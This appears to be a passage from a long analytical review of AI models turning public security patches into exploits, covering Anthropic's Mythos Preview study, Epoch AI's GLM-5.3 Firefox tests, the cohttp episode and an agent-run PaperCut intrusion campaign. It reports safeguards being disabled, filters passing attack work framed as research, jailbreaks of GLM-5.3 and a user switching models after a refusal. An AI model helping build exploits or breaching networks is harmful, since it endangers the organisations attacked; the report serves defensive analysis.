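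Microsoft normally publishes Windows patches and advisories together on the second Tuesday of the month, so most of the delay comes from installation. Autopatch, for example, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices. This schedule suggests that many computers in a well-run organisation would still be vulnerable when Mythos Preview finished all eight exploits. Xiao and colleagues go further and write that the model would have finished before any of these devices received the update. The schedule doesn't establish that, because some devices may get the patch well before day seven.

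### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's advisories rate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and administrators can use the ratings to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and five of the other seven. The ratings therefore didn't predict which flaws the model could trigger. Xiao and colleagues think that Microsoft calibrates the ratings to human researchers and may have to change them.

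The 13 out of 14 result is weaker evidence against the ratings than it looks, because a crash isn't an exploit. The split of the eight full exploits between high and low ratings would be more useful, but Xiao and colleagues mention only that one was for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". A forecast of exploitation also depends on whether attackers want to use a flaw, which a laboratory test can't measure.

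Still, that one exploit shows that a model can write an exploit for a vulnerability with a low rating. Administrators who postpone low-rated patches are partly relying on a shortage of people with the skill and time to exploit the vulnerabilities. That shortage protects them less when a model can produce an exploit for about $2,000.

### From N-days to "N-hours"

Xiao and colleagues conclude that "N-day" has become misleading and that "N-hour" is more accurate. They write that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise.

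Their results support a narrower claim. Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox patches and 38% of the Windows ones. The Windows patches came from two months and all fixed the same kind of flaw, and the exploits cost $15,700 in total. Some of the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. These limits offer defenders little comfort because they can't tell in advance which patches a model will exploit.

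The claim about expertise is plausible for Mythos Preview, which worked with a simple harness and no human steering. With slightly older models, the work still took a lot of human effort. Elastic's *Patch diff to SYSTEM* describes how a security researcher built an exploit from a January 2026 Windows patch. Opus 4.5 found the flaw within minutes, but the exploit took about three weeks of nights and weekends spent "poking and prodding the model along". With Opus 4.6 and the techniques and tools from the first attempt, the same kind of work took hours. The techniques may have helped as much as the newer model did.

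The researchers also switched off the safeguards, which would have hindered an ordinary customer. The day after the study, Anthropic published test results for Mythos 5 and for Fable 5, the version with additional safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect security work, they pass it to Opus 4.8. In the study, Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones, even with its own safeguards off. A customer who wanted "N-hour" exploits from Fable 5 would therefore have to get past the filters first, a protection that open-weight models lack.

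As in ExploitBench, the Firefox exploits attacked the engine as a separate program, so the agent didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox. Xiao and colleagues adapted Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, whose set-up Jang and colleagues describe as "mitigation-free". The Windows exploits had to defeat the kernel's protections, but they only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A complete attack through a web page might need a Firefox exploit, a sandbox escape and a Windows exploit. The study tested the Firefox and Windows exploits separately and didn't try to combine them.

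Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five attacks built with a newer, unreleased model. One ran code through Chrome after a single click, and another was a one-click exploit chain for Safari. The Chrome attack escaped the browser's sandbox, according to Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026). The model had found the flaws itself, so these attacks don't show how quickly it could have worked from a patch. But they are strong evidence that models can attack an engine when it is running inside its browser.

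Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection are still separate jobs from building it. These jobs can take longer than 12 hours. "N-hours" therefore fairly describes how long it can take to build an exploit, but not how long it takes to break into an organisation.

### Tests by other groups

Anthropic was measuring its own model, Mythos Preview, and few outsiders had the access needed to check the results. No other group appears to have repeated the study, but several have run similar tests, and their results mostly agree with Anthropic's.

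The strongest outside evidence on Mythos Preview itself is its result on ExploitBench, where it exploited 44% of the V8 flaws even with V8's protections on, the same rate as on Firefox. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also concludes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It explains that some testers had found the two models about equal because they had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

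The kernel study by Jang and colleagues partly checks the Windows results. Without a trigger, no model in it solved more than one of the 20 Windows tasks, which fits Anthropic's finding that its public models couldn't complete a Windows exploit. The study didn't test Mythos Preview. On Linux, agents in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reproduced more than half of 100 patched kernel flaws, including some reported after the models' training cutoffs.

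*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a test from November, is the closest match to Anthropic's design. It gave agents 100 pairs of compiled programs, one from before a security fix and one from after. The agents had no source code, function names or advisory. As in Anthropic's test, the companies' safeguards were off, and a trigger had to affect only the older version. To prove an exploit, the agent had to read a secret from a separate machine, and the researchers checked by hand how it had obtained the secret.

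| Test | Model | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 patches, best of three attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | 78% | 44% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 11% |
| Windows, 21 patches, best of three attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 38% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 0% |
| *CyberBinGym*, 100 patches, one attempt | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

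In all three tests, the agents triggered far more flaws than they exploited. GPT-5.6 averaged just over two hours per program, which also supports the claim that the work now takes hours. An average run cost $28, or about $140 per exploit. That is much less than the $2,000 for Windows, but the programs were easier targets because they lacked several standard protections.

*CyberBinGym* also measures how much the patch itself helps, which Anthropic didn't test. On 20 of the programs, giving GPT-5.6 the fixed version raised its trigger rate from 55% to 90% and its exploit rate from 10% to 25%. The increase in exploits is only three programs, so it could be luck. The records also show that in 17 of 26 successful attacks, comparing the program with its fixed version led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In four others, GPT-5.6 rated the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better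 one. Anthropic's grader would have rejected those four, although an attacker could still have used them.

When Wijayadi and colleagues added the standard protections to the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, it exploited only two of them. This probably exaggerates the effect of the protections, because agents often fail to repeat a success. In a separate set of three runs on 20 programs, GPT-5.6 exploited 11.7% on an average run, 20% in at least one of two runs and 25% in at least one of three. Those rates imply that it exploited two programs twice and three programs once, so after exploiting a program in one run, it had about a 29% chance of exploiting it in another. At that rate, it would have exploited about six of the original 20 programs again without the added protections. The fall from about six to two is weak evidence that the protections help, because the samples are small.

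### Newer models

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's security tests. Mythos 5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on exploit development. The card's four capability tests include ExploitBench and an older Firefox test but not the N-day study, so there is no direct measurement of how many more patches the newer models could exploit, or how much faster.

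Newer models also depend less on patches to find flaws in Windows. Kim and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5, compiled parts of the Windows kernel with no patch, advisory or hint. The agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The runs cost about $53,500, or roughly $370 per unknown flaw. Each crash that Mythos Preview produced from a patch cost $120. The two figures come from different models and set-ups, and Kim and colleagues required only a crash. Still, the figures suggest that a patch now saves an attacker a few hundred dollars of searching, and that most of the cost is in building the exploit.

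A fair comparison of Anthropic's newest models with Mythos Preview would require testing them all on new patches. Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, months after the flaws fixed by the original 39 patches became public, so its training data may include descriptions of them.

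## An open-weight model and fixes that users do not yet have

Few people could use Claude Mythos Preview when it built its Firefox exploits, and Anthropic's researchers had picked out the patches for it. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had to find the patches itself. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

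### How the test worked

The fixes were already in Firefox's public source code, but Mozilla had not yet shipped the versions that contained them, so the attacks would have worked even on someone who installed every update the day it came out.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on a German technology site, GLM-5.3 received a Firefox version, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on that version's release day. After a single instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, it worked without help. Mozilla describes such fixes in the code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes were security fixes. It also chose which flaws to exploit and planned the attack.

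The goal was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The same access would let an attacker steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) write in their summary of the study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, that they wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to find an exploit, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

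This was harder than Anthropic's Firefox test because the model had to find the security fixes among all the other changes and attack the whole browser, not only the JavaScript engine. But GLM-5.3 could choose which flaws to exploit and needed only one working attack per version, while Mythos Preview had to exploit each assigned flaw. GLM-5.3's six out of six is therefore not a better score than Mythos Preview's eight out of 18.

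### The flaw that nobody had published

In one attempt that Ament and colleagues outline, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory error and used the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file, so it added several more stages to the attack. It also diagnosed crashes and abandoned approaches that weren't working, both of which the GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents had been bad at.

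Every successful attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished vulnerability. The published flaw gave the model only limited control of the browser, and the unpublished one let it reach the files. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished flaw on its own in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

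So on those versions the experiment tested whether the model could both work from a fix and find an unknown flaw. Keeping fixes private would have prevented only the first, and might not have stopped the attacks, since a model that can find one unknown flaw may be able to find another to replace the published one. Running the model without access to the fixes would show how much they contributed.

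The second flaw also makes the results less general. The latest versions shared this unpublished flaw, so some of the successes depended on the same lucky find. Ament and colleagues expect its removal to make future attacks of this kind more difficult, and nobody has yet shown that GLM-5.3 can do the same to version 159.0. The six versions tested were 156.0, 157.0 and 158.0, plus one small follow-up release to each. A follow-up release probably shares nearly all its code with the version before it, so these were closer to three tests than six. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 61% for six successes out of six, and 44% for three out of three.

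### What the attacks cost

The $1,000 per version covers only the computing for an attack once everything was ready. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and the experiments needed to build a realistic offline environment. The six attacks account for about $6,000 of that, so more than 90% of the money went on other things. Averaged over the six versions, the total comes to about $17,000 or more per version.

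A real attacker's costs would fall between the two figures. Epoch AI needed an offline copy of what was available on each release day, whereas an attacker can use the live internet. The attacker would still have to test which instructions and tools work, which may have been a large part of Epoch AI's costs. This somewhat weakens the comparison with an unsophisticated attacker, because someone with little money couldn't have paid for that testing. But a group that attacked every new Firefox version for a year would pay for it only once, and others could copy the method if it leaked.

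### The failure on Chrome

Epoch AI spent around $100,000 trying to get GLM-5.3 to do the same to Google's Chrome, but the model never succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, because better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer planned to release the weights in early November and whose early scores on security tests looked better than GLM-5.3's.

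Other models have helped people break into Chrome. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW built a Chrome attack in six days with the help of a public OpenAI model. The attack combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed, and ran the attackers' code on Windows. People took part in the work, and it didn't test how fast a model could work from unreleased fixes. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Chrome is beyond the reach of current models.

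Because the model failed on Chrome, its success on Firefox can't be assumed to hold for other software. With a similar set-up and budget, it succeeded on every version of Firefox and no version of Chrome. Perhaps Chrome has stronger protections, or perhaps Firefox contained an unpublished flaw that was easy to find.

### Safeguards that never triggered

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the test, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had presented the task as a security exercise, but they write that nothing else distinguished their actions from those of a real attacker.

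Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August, described several safeguards that Z.ai had added, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The company had designed them to let through legitimate uses such as authorised security testing. If the filters took the task for a security exercise, they did roughly what Z.ai intended, and Epoch AI's purpose really was research. But an attacker can describe a task in the same way, so a provider that relies on the stated purpose will let many attackers through unless it also checks who the customer is. The test doesn't show how the filters would have treated an openly criminal request.

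Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried to bypass the model's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had reached a similar view of the previous model, finding in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits (CAISI, 2026).

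Better filters would protect only the hosted versions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run the model and remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that people also get around the safeguards of closed models, but that a closed lab can then fix those safeguards. Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Filters on hosted models might still deter some attackers, since the $1,000 estimate uses hosted prices and running a large model privately takes more money and effort.

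### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders have as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a smaller gap across all kinds of task, averaging four months since January 2026.

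Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the gap on security tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. The range comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but only as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, released seven months before it.

| Who compared | Open-weight model | About as good as | Gap |
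|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI, security tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, index of security tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3 seems to be closer to the best closed models at building exploits than the index suggests. If Lee and Barry counted back from its release in August, by their estimate it matched the best closed models of January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 solved fewer than 2% of the tasks on *ExploitGym*, while GLM-5.3 solved 15% with an ordinary harness and Mythos Preview solved 17%. These runs came from different research groups and may have had different time limits. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos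 Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests also found the two models close. Mythos Preview came out in April, so GLM-5.3 may have been only about four months behind in this kind of work.

No one has run an open-weight and a closed model on the same unreleased Firefox fixes, so the gap between them on this task is unmeasured. Closed models have also improved. In October, an unreleased Anthropic model had a working attack on Chrome, while GLM-5.3 was failing to produce one.

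### The cohttp bug

GLM-5.3 could read the code of each fix, but an episode from August 2026 suggests that an agent may need much less. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, quotes an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. After a security flaw turned up in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and receive web pages, the developers shared a fix publicly for discussion. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving suspicious requests of a type that attackers use to try to reach files outside the permitted folder. Developers usually discuss such a fix for several days, and he would ordinarily see nothing wrong with taking up to two weeks to release it.

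Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for fixes. The timing fits, but people scanning the internet for old flaws send websites requests of this type all the time. Knowing how many the site receives in an ordinary ten minutes would help show whether these were linked to the cohttp fix. The requests were only probes, and nothing in Willison's account indicates that anyone broke in.

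Madhavapeddy gave his own agents a rough idea of the bug, and they found it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available". Claude Fable refused the task, but this delayed him very little because he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did it.

This is one bug in one library, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could tell at once when an agent had found it. An attacker following a rumour might have to check many false leads. Still, the result is consistent with *CVE-Bench*, where newer agents found most of the flaws when told only that a serious one existed. A rumour about a small library gives an agent the place to look and the kind of mistake to look for, so it may be nearly as useful as an advisory.

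### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo is an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Many researchers give a company up to 90 days, a custom that Google's Project Zero team made popular. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes one objection from security researcher Himanshu Anand, that the custom assumes the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who has spotted it. That is less likely when many people can run similar models on the same code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly found the same unpublished Firefox flaw.

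Long embargoes are still common. In October, Willison (2026) reproduced the planned timeline for a serious flaw in PHP, the language that runs WordPress and much of the web. The security company Wiz found the flaw on 19 August with the help of AI models and reported it five days later. PHP's developers acknowledged the report after four weeks, and the patch was due a month after that. The plan relied on nobody else finding the flaw in the 58 days between the report and the patch, even though AI models had already helped Wiz find it.

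Willison said of the cohttp episode that finding flaws this quickly "appears incompatible with existing open source embargo practices", and that projects need new processes. Schneier, a well-known security writer, quoted both men and added only that a rumour of an exploit is enough for an agent to find it. Neither Willison nor Schneier said what the new processes should be.

The episode is an argument against embargoes that leak. If nobody outside the group hears anything, an agent has no rumour to follow, and the remaining danger is that somebody finds the flaw independently. Secrecy about the fix then becomes more valuable, but a long delay also becomes more dangerous. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, however, that warning a project's developers changes what they do, and that an observer may be able to guess from those changes that something is wrong.

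### Changing how projects publish fixes

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Mozilla has paid staff and could probably do this by reorganising its work. It would be harder for volunteer projects, many of which rely on strangers to review and test changes in public. A fix that only two or three people have seen is more likely to break something or leave part of the flaw open. These projects would also need somewhere private to build and test the software, and would have to decide whom to trust with access. The secrecy ends on release day, when the source code becomes public and users who are slow to update face the ordinary patch gap.

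An easier option is to publish the fix but give fewer hints about it. Mozilla already describes its security fixes blandly, but GLM-5.3 still recognised them. Holding back the tests that accompany a fix should hide more, since they can reveal how to trigger the flaw, but without them other developers can't easily check that a later change hasn't brought the flaw back. Vague descriptions also mislead people who maintain their own copies of the software and need to know which changes are urgent. The models are good at recognising security fixes and busy volunteers may not be, so this approach could harm defenders more than attackers.

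Faster releases shorten the time in which an exploit is useful. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. The six versions that Epoch AI attacked covered 40 days, or just under a week each. An attacker who started on release day and used the full 48 hours would have had nearly five days left on average before the next version, assuming it contained the fix. An exploit that takes 12 hours to build would therefore still be useful for days, even with weekly releases. Weekly releases also leave less time for testing, and organisations that check each update before installing it, like the Larkfile hospital, would have to do so every week or fall behind.

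Small projects are already short of time. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Around three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention, so the project can't ignore the reports. Getting a CVE identifier through GitHub used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood has been releasing fixes without one. Administrators who rely on CVE entries to decide what to install may not notice those fixes until later.

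The Epoch AI researchers also suggest that developers avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could chain the flaws. Spacing out the fixes would leave a known flaw unfixed for longer and require someone to judge which flaws could be chained. The Firefox attacks show the risk, because the model used a flaw it had found itself to fill in for a missing stage.

A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists Madhavapeddy's proposals, which include private development and continuous shipping, or releasing each fix as soon as it is ready. The list also includes virtual patching, where a company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that look like the attack until the owner can update. Virtual patching could protect a server within hours, but it doesn't protect desktop programs, and a small project's users would depend on a commercial service. Madhavapeddy also asked for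 access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders its strongest models, because small teams of maintainers don't have it.

None of these changes would help much with devices that get updates slowly. According to KIberblick, the researchers are most worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where a fix often takes weeks or months to arrive. Much of that software is closed-source, so an attacker would have to work from compiled code. Mythos Preview did this with Windows, but Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can.

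## The PaperCut attacks of August and September 2026

Most laboratory tests of agents stop once the exploit works. In a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, agents also carried out much of the attack on real organisations. On 31 August 2026, the attacker's computer downloaded a security advisory that PaperCut had published four days earlier. Just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a server in Australia. About two days after the download, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers.

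GreyNoise (2026), a security company that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the campaign hour by hour. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, published the same day, adds detail from the attacker's own files. While investigating a break-in, Blackpoint's analysts found a folder the attacker had left open to the web, containing the campaign's code, target lists and working notes. These files are unusually good evidence, but this attacker was careless, and more careful ones may work differently.

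### An advisory that held back the details

Attackers were using the flaws before PaperCut knew about them. PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), written by the company's chief executive, dates the first report to 9:42 a.m. on 27 August, Australian time, when an education customer described a break-in. By midday the company was assuming the flaw was a zero-day. It published an advisory that day and an emergency patch at 2:10 the next morning. NCSC (2026), the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, also warned that attackers had used the flaw before any update existed. These first attacks seem to have been few. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress had seen limited exploitation at two customers.

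The attacker who started on 31 August was exploiting N-days and probably didn't have the original exploit, since they downloaded the advisory and worked out the flaws from it.

PaperCut had expected a second wave of attacks. In 2023, much of the damage from an earlier PaperCut flaw came after the details were public and more groups began exploiting it. This time the company withheld the full explanation, but by 28 August it had disclosed that one flaw let anyone change certain settings without logging in, and that another let someone who controlled those settings run code. On 30 August, according to PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), it added traces from real attacks so that customers could check their own servers. The chief executive acknowledged that even minor clues like these can help someone recreate an exploit.

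When the attacker's agents started work, they could read much more than the original advisory, because other companies had published further details. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) already included a technical overview on 28 August.

They also had the patch. An emergency patch usually changes little besides the flaw itself, so the relevant lines are easier to find than in an ordinary update. PaperCut is written in Java, and compiled Java programs are fairly easy to turn back into readable code, which makes comparing the patched and unpatched versions much simpler than it is for Windows. On 30 August, Paganini (2026) reported in *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* that 47% of tracked installations were still running unpatched versions.

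### From download to launch

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patch |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker's computer downloads the advisory and the old and new versions of PaperCut |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 16:04 | The operator gets a request for permission to continue |
| 16:35 | The agents build a private test network |
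| 18:39 | The attacker runs code on a real server, in Australia |
| 19:14 | The target list excludes 28 countries |
| 21:00 | The attacker has full control of the Australian victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut releases its third emergency patch |
| 08:30 | The main campaign begins |
| 23:12 | The attacker has broken into more than 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | GreyNoise records the last break-in of the day |

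The agents did several jobs at once, and half an hour after the download they were already listing possible targets, before they had an exploit. The test network contained a vulnerable copy of PaperCut, eight invented users, and a server of the kind that manages an organisation's accounts. CVE-GENIE's agents often got stuck building a vulnerable copy of the software, but PaperCut comes with an installer, and the attacker could download the right version directly.

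The attacker had experience before starting the PaperCut project. Attacks on other companies' products had been coming from the same internet address since early July, and the list of countries to avoid came from previous campaigns. GreyNoise emphasises that the attacker began with an "empty workspace", which is accurate only for the PaperCut project.

The first break-in came four days after the patch. That is not especially fast, since attackers often needed less than a week even before capable agents existed. But this attacker started only after most of the four days had passed, and went from reading the advisory to breaking into a server in an afternoon.

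### Who wrote the exploit

Published accounts differ on whether the attacker used AI to develop the exploits. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, wrote that the attacker built a working exploit and then handed the break-ins to AI agents. But Markovic was summarising GreyNoise, which reported that the attacker also used AI to develop and test the exploits. Blackpoint Cyber found working notes from the development stage that read like a coding assistant's, with references to work "requested by user". AI therefore probably did much of the development, but the files don't identify the model behind every change, and a person may have written some of the code.

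It is also unclear how much of the exploit was new. The agents began by searching the web for public exploits, but neither company reports the results. On 31 August, the same day, Rapid7 noted that a public module for testing whether the attack worked had become available. According to Blackpoint, the attacker added this module later, for servers where the existing exploit was unreliable. That order suggests that the first exploit came from somewhere else, but it could still have been based on published explanations.

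Rohlf's objection to the GPT-4 experiment therefore applies here too. The campaign shows that agents could turn whatever was public on the fourth day into working attacks, but it can't show that they worked out an exploit from the advisory and the patch alone.

### What happened to the 440 servers

GreyNoise matched the 440 servers to 395 named organisations in 48 countries, though it couldn't identify some victims. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to any interest in schools.

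Many organisations manage all their staff accounts and computers through one central system, called a domain. Someone with a domain administrator's rights can control nearly everything in it, so this was the most serious outcome that GreyNoise counted:

| How far the attacker got | Servers | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Took passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
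| Took deeper secrets from the operating system or domain | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the domain | 12 | 3% |

The total of 12 may be one too low, because GreyNoise's timeline includes full control of the Australian network, but its breakdown by country lists no such case in Australia.

The attacker didn't follow up every break-in, and some victims went several days before anything more happened, so the 3% is not a success rate either. Nobody knows how many of the other 428 networks the attacker would have taken over if it had seriously tried each one. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

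The campaign's most quoted figure is that the attacker broke into 11 organisations within 26 seconds of the launch. The exploit and targets were ready by then, so the figure measures how many attacks the attacker could run at once. An ordinary script can run many attacks at once, and criminals were already automating mass attacks on easy flaws well before 2026. The pace fell quickly. The attacker reached 78 organisations in the first hour, or one every 46 seconds, and then averaged about 11 servers an hour for the rest of the day.

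GreyNoise describes "hundreds of AI agents", while Blackpoint Cyber found an ordinary program that could attack up to 200 servers at a time. In Blackpoint's account, the AI mainly worked out why some attacks had failed, changed the program and decided which servers to try again. Both descriptions could be right if agents launched and supervised the program in many sessions. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much of the campaign needed a language model.

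The attacker's goal remains unknown. In The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026), a Blackpoint analyst said the methods were consistent with gaining initial access, which criminals often sell to others, but that Blackpoint couldn't confirm this. A later analysis by the security company Hunt.io, *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, found stolen data from 46 domains packaged for reuse and live connections into 45 victims' networks. Hunt.io gave the victims' details to national cybersecurity response teams before publishing.

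### What stopped or slowed the attacks

A Cloudflare web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website, protected at least one server. It could block the attack without identifying who or what was sending the requests.

The attacker's notes give a wider picture of failure. On 1 September the attacker passed 517 targets to the main program, and a file from that day sorts 291 failures by cause:

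| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack reached its last step but the expected output never appeared | 161 |
| The attacker's code ran but couldn't create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server didn't accept the change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other faults | 2 |

Subtracting the failures from the targets leaves 226, close to the more than 223 break-ins GreyNoise counted that day. The match may be a coincidence, because the attacker's code had run on 60 of the "failed" servers, which GreyNoise would presumably count as break-ins.

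Some of the failures seem to be the result of ordinary precautions. Of the 60 servers that ran the attacker's code without creating the account, 19 had denied the code the necessary rights, as happens when an organisation gives a program no more power than it needs. Other failures had nothing to do with security. Seven of the 60 weren't running Windows, which the attacker's command required. Blackpoint Cyber doesn't say how many of the 291 had been patched.

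Hardening also affected what the attacker could do after breaking in. Some of the domain takeovers depended on flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched, or on PaperCut having domain administrator rights. Security software on some servers blocked the attacker's programs for collecting passwords.

These defences did not always work for long. The agents noted each obstacle and what to try next, and later versions of the code took a different approach where the security software had interfered. The program could retry unfinished targets for up to 100 rounds, and the agents noted whether a server had refused access or was just slow so that the next round could treat the two differently. Hunt.io counted 2,165 logged attempts.

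Like CVE-GENIE's agents, the attacker's agents wrote a faulty check for success. It looked for a certain phrase in the output, but the phrase was part of the command, so the check passed before anything had worked. This error was also found, and the check was soon made stricter.

Patching was harder than usual because PaperCut issued three emergency patches in five days. The last came out eight minutes before the main campaign began, at about 4:30 a.m. US Eastern time. Rapid7 warned that customers with only the earlier patches were not fully protected. It isn't known whether any of the 440 servers had an earlier patch installed. On the first day, PaperCut had also told customers to block access to their servers from the public internet, which was the simplest precaution. By 10 September, it reported that most customers had either done this or installed a patch, and that new break-ins had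 slowed considerably.

Monitoring also helped, though it couldn't prevent the first break-in. PaperCut credits the first customer's security team with noticing the intruder quickly and isolating the server, which preserved the evidence PaperCut needed to start on a patch.

### How much the operator decided

SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) quotes GreyNoise as saying that nearly all the tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". Blackpoint's analysts write that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The two companies agree on most of the facts, but GreyNoise was counting tasks, while Blackpoint was asking whether AI had run the campaign without a person.

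A count of tasks makes human steering look less important than it was. An agent may run a thousand commands because of one instruction, and that instruction may determine who gets attacked. The published evidence contains several points at which a person was, or may have been, involved:

- Someone chose PaperCut. This set the goal, so it doesn't count as steering during the attack.
- Eighty minutes after the download, the operator received a request for permission to continue. The work went on within five minutes, so the answer was presumably yes. GreyNoise doesn't report what the request was about. Coding harnesses often ask before running a command, and the operator may have approved it without much thought.
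- The operator interrupted a long scan. The agent's notes then listed improvements, including a quick check to skip servers that weren't running PaperCut.
- The list of countries to avoid changed during the campaign, which looks like a person's decision.
- Days passed between some break-ins and the next step. GreyNoise puts this down to inaction by the attacker, so the agents may have been waiting for instructions.

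However, GreyNoise records that a bug was found and fixed automatically on the afternoon of 1 September while the campaign continued. Blackpoint also describes many rounds in which the code failed, was changed and ran again, with no sign in the published notes that a person had diagnosed the fault. The operator seems to have supervised the campaign and set its limits, while the agents did most of the engineering.

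Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits without human steering, but only on test machines. The PaperCut agents got into real networks with real defences, but they had some help from a person and perhaps from public exploits. The PaperCut flaws were also easier to exploit, since neither was a memory error. The campaign is strong evidence that this kind of division of labour works for an attacker, but weaker evidence of what the agents could have done alone.

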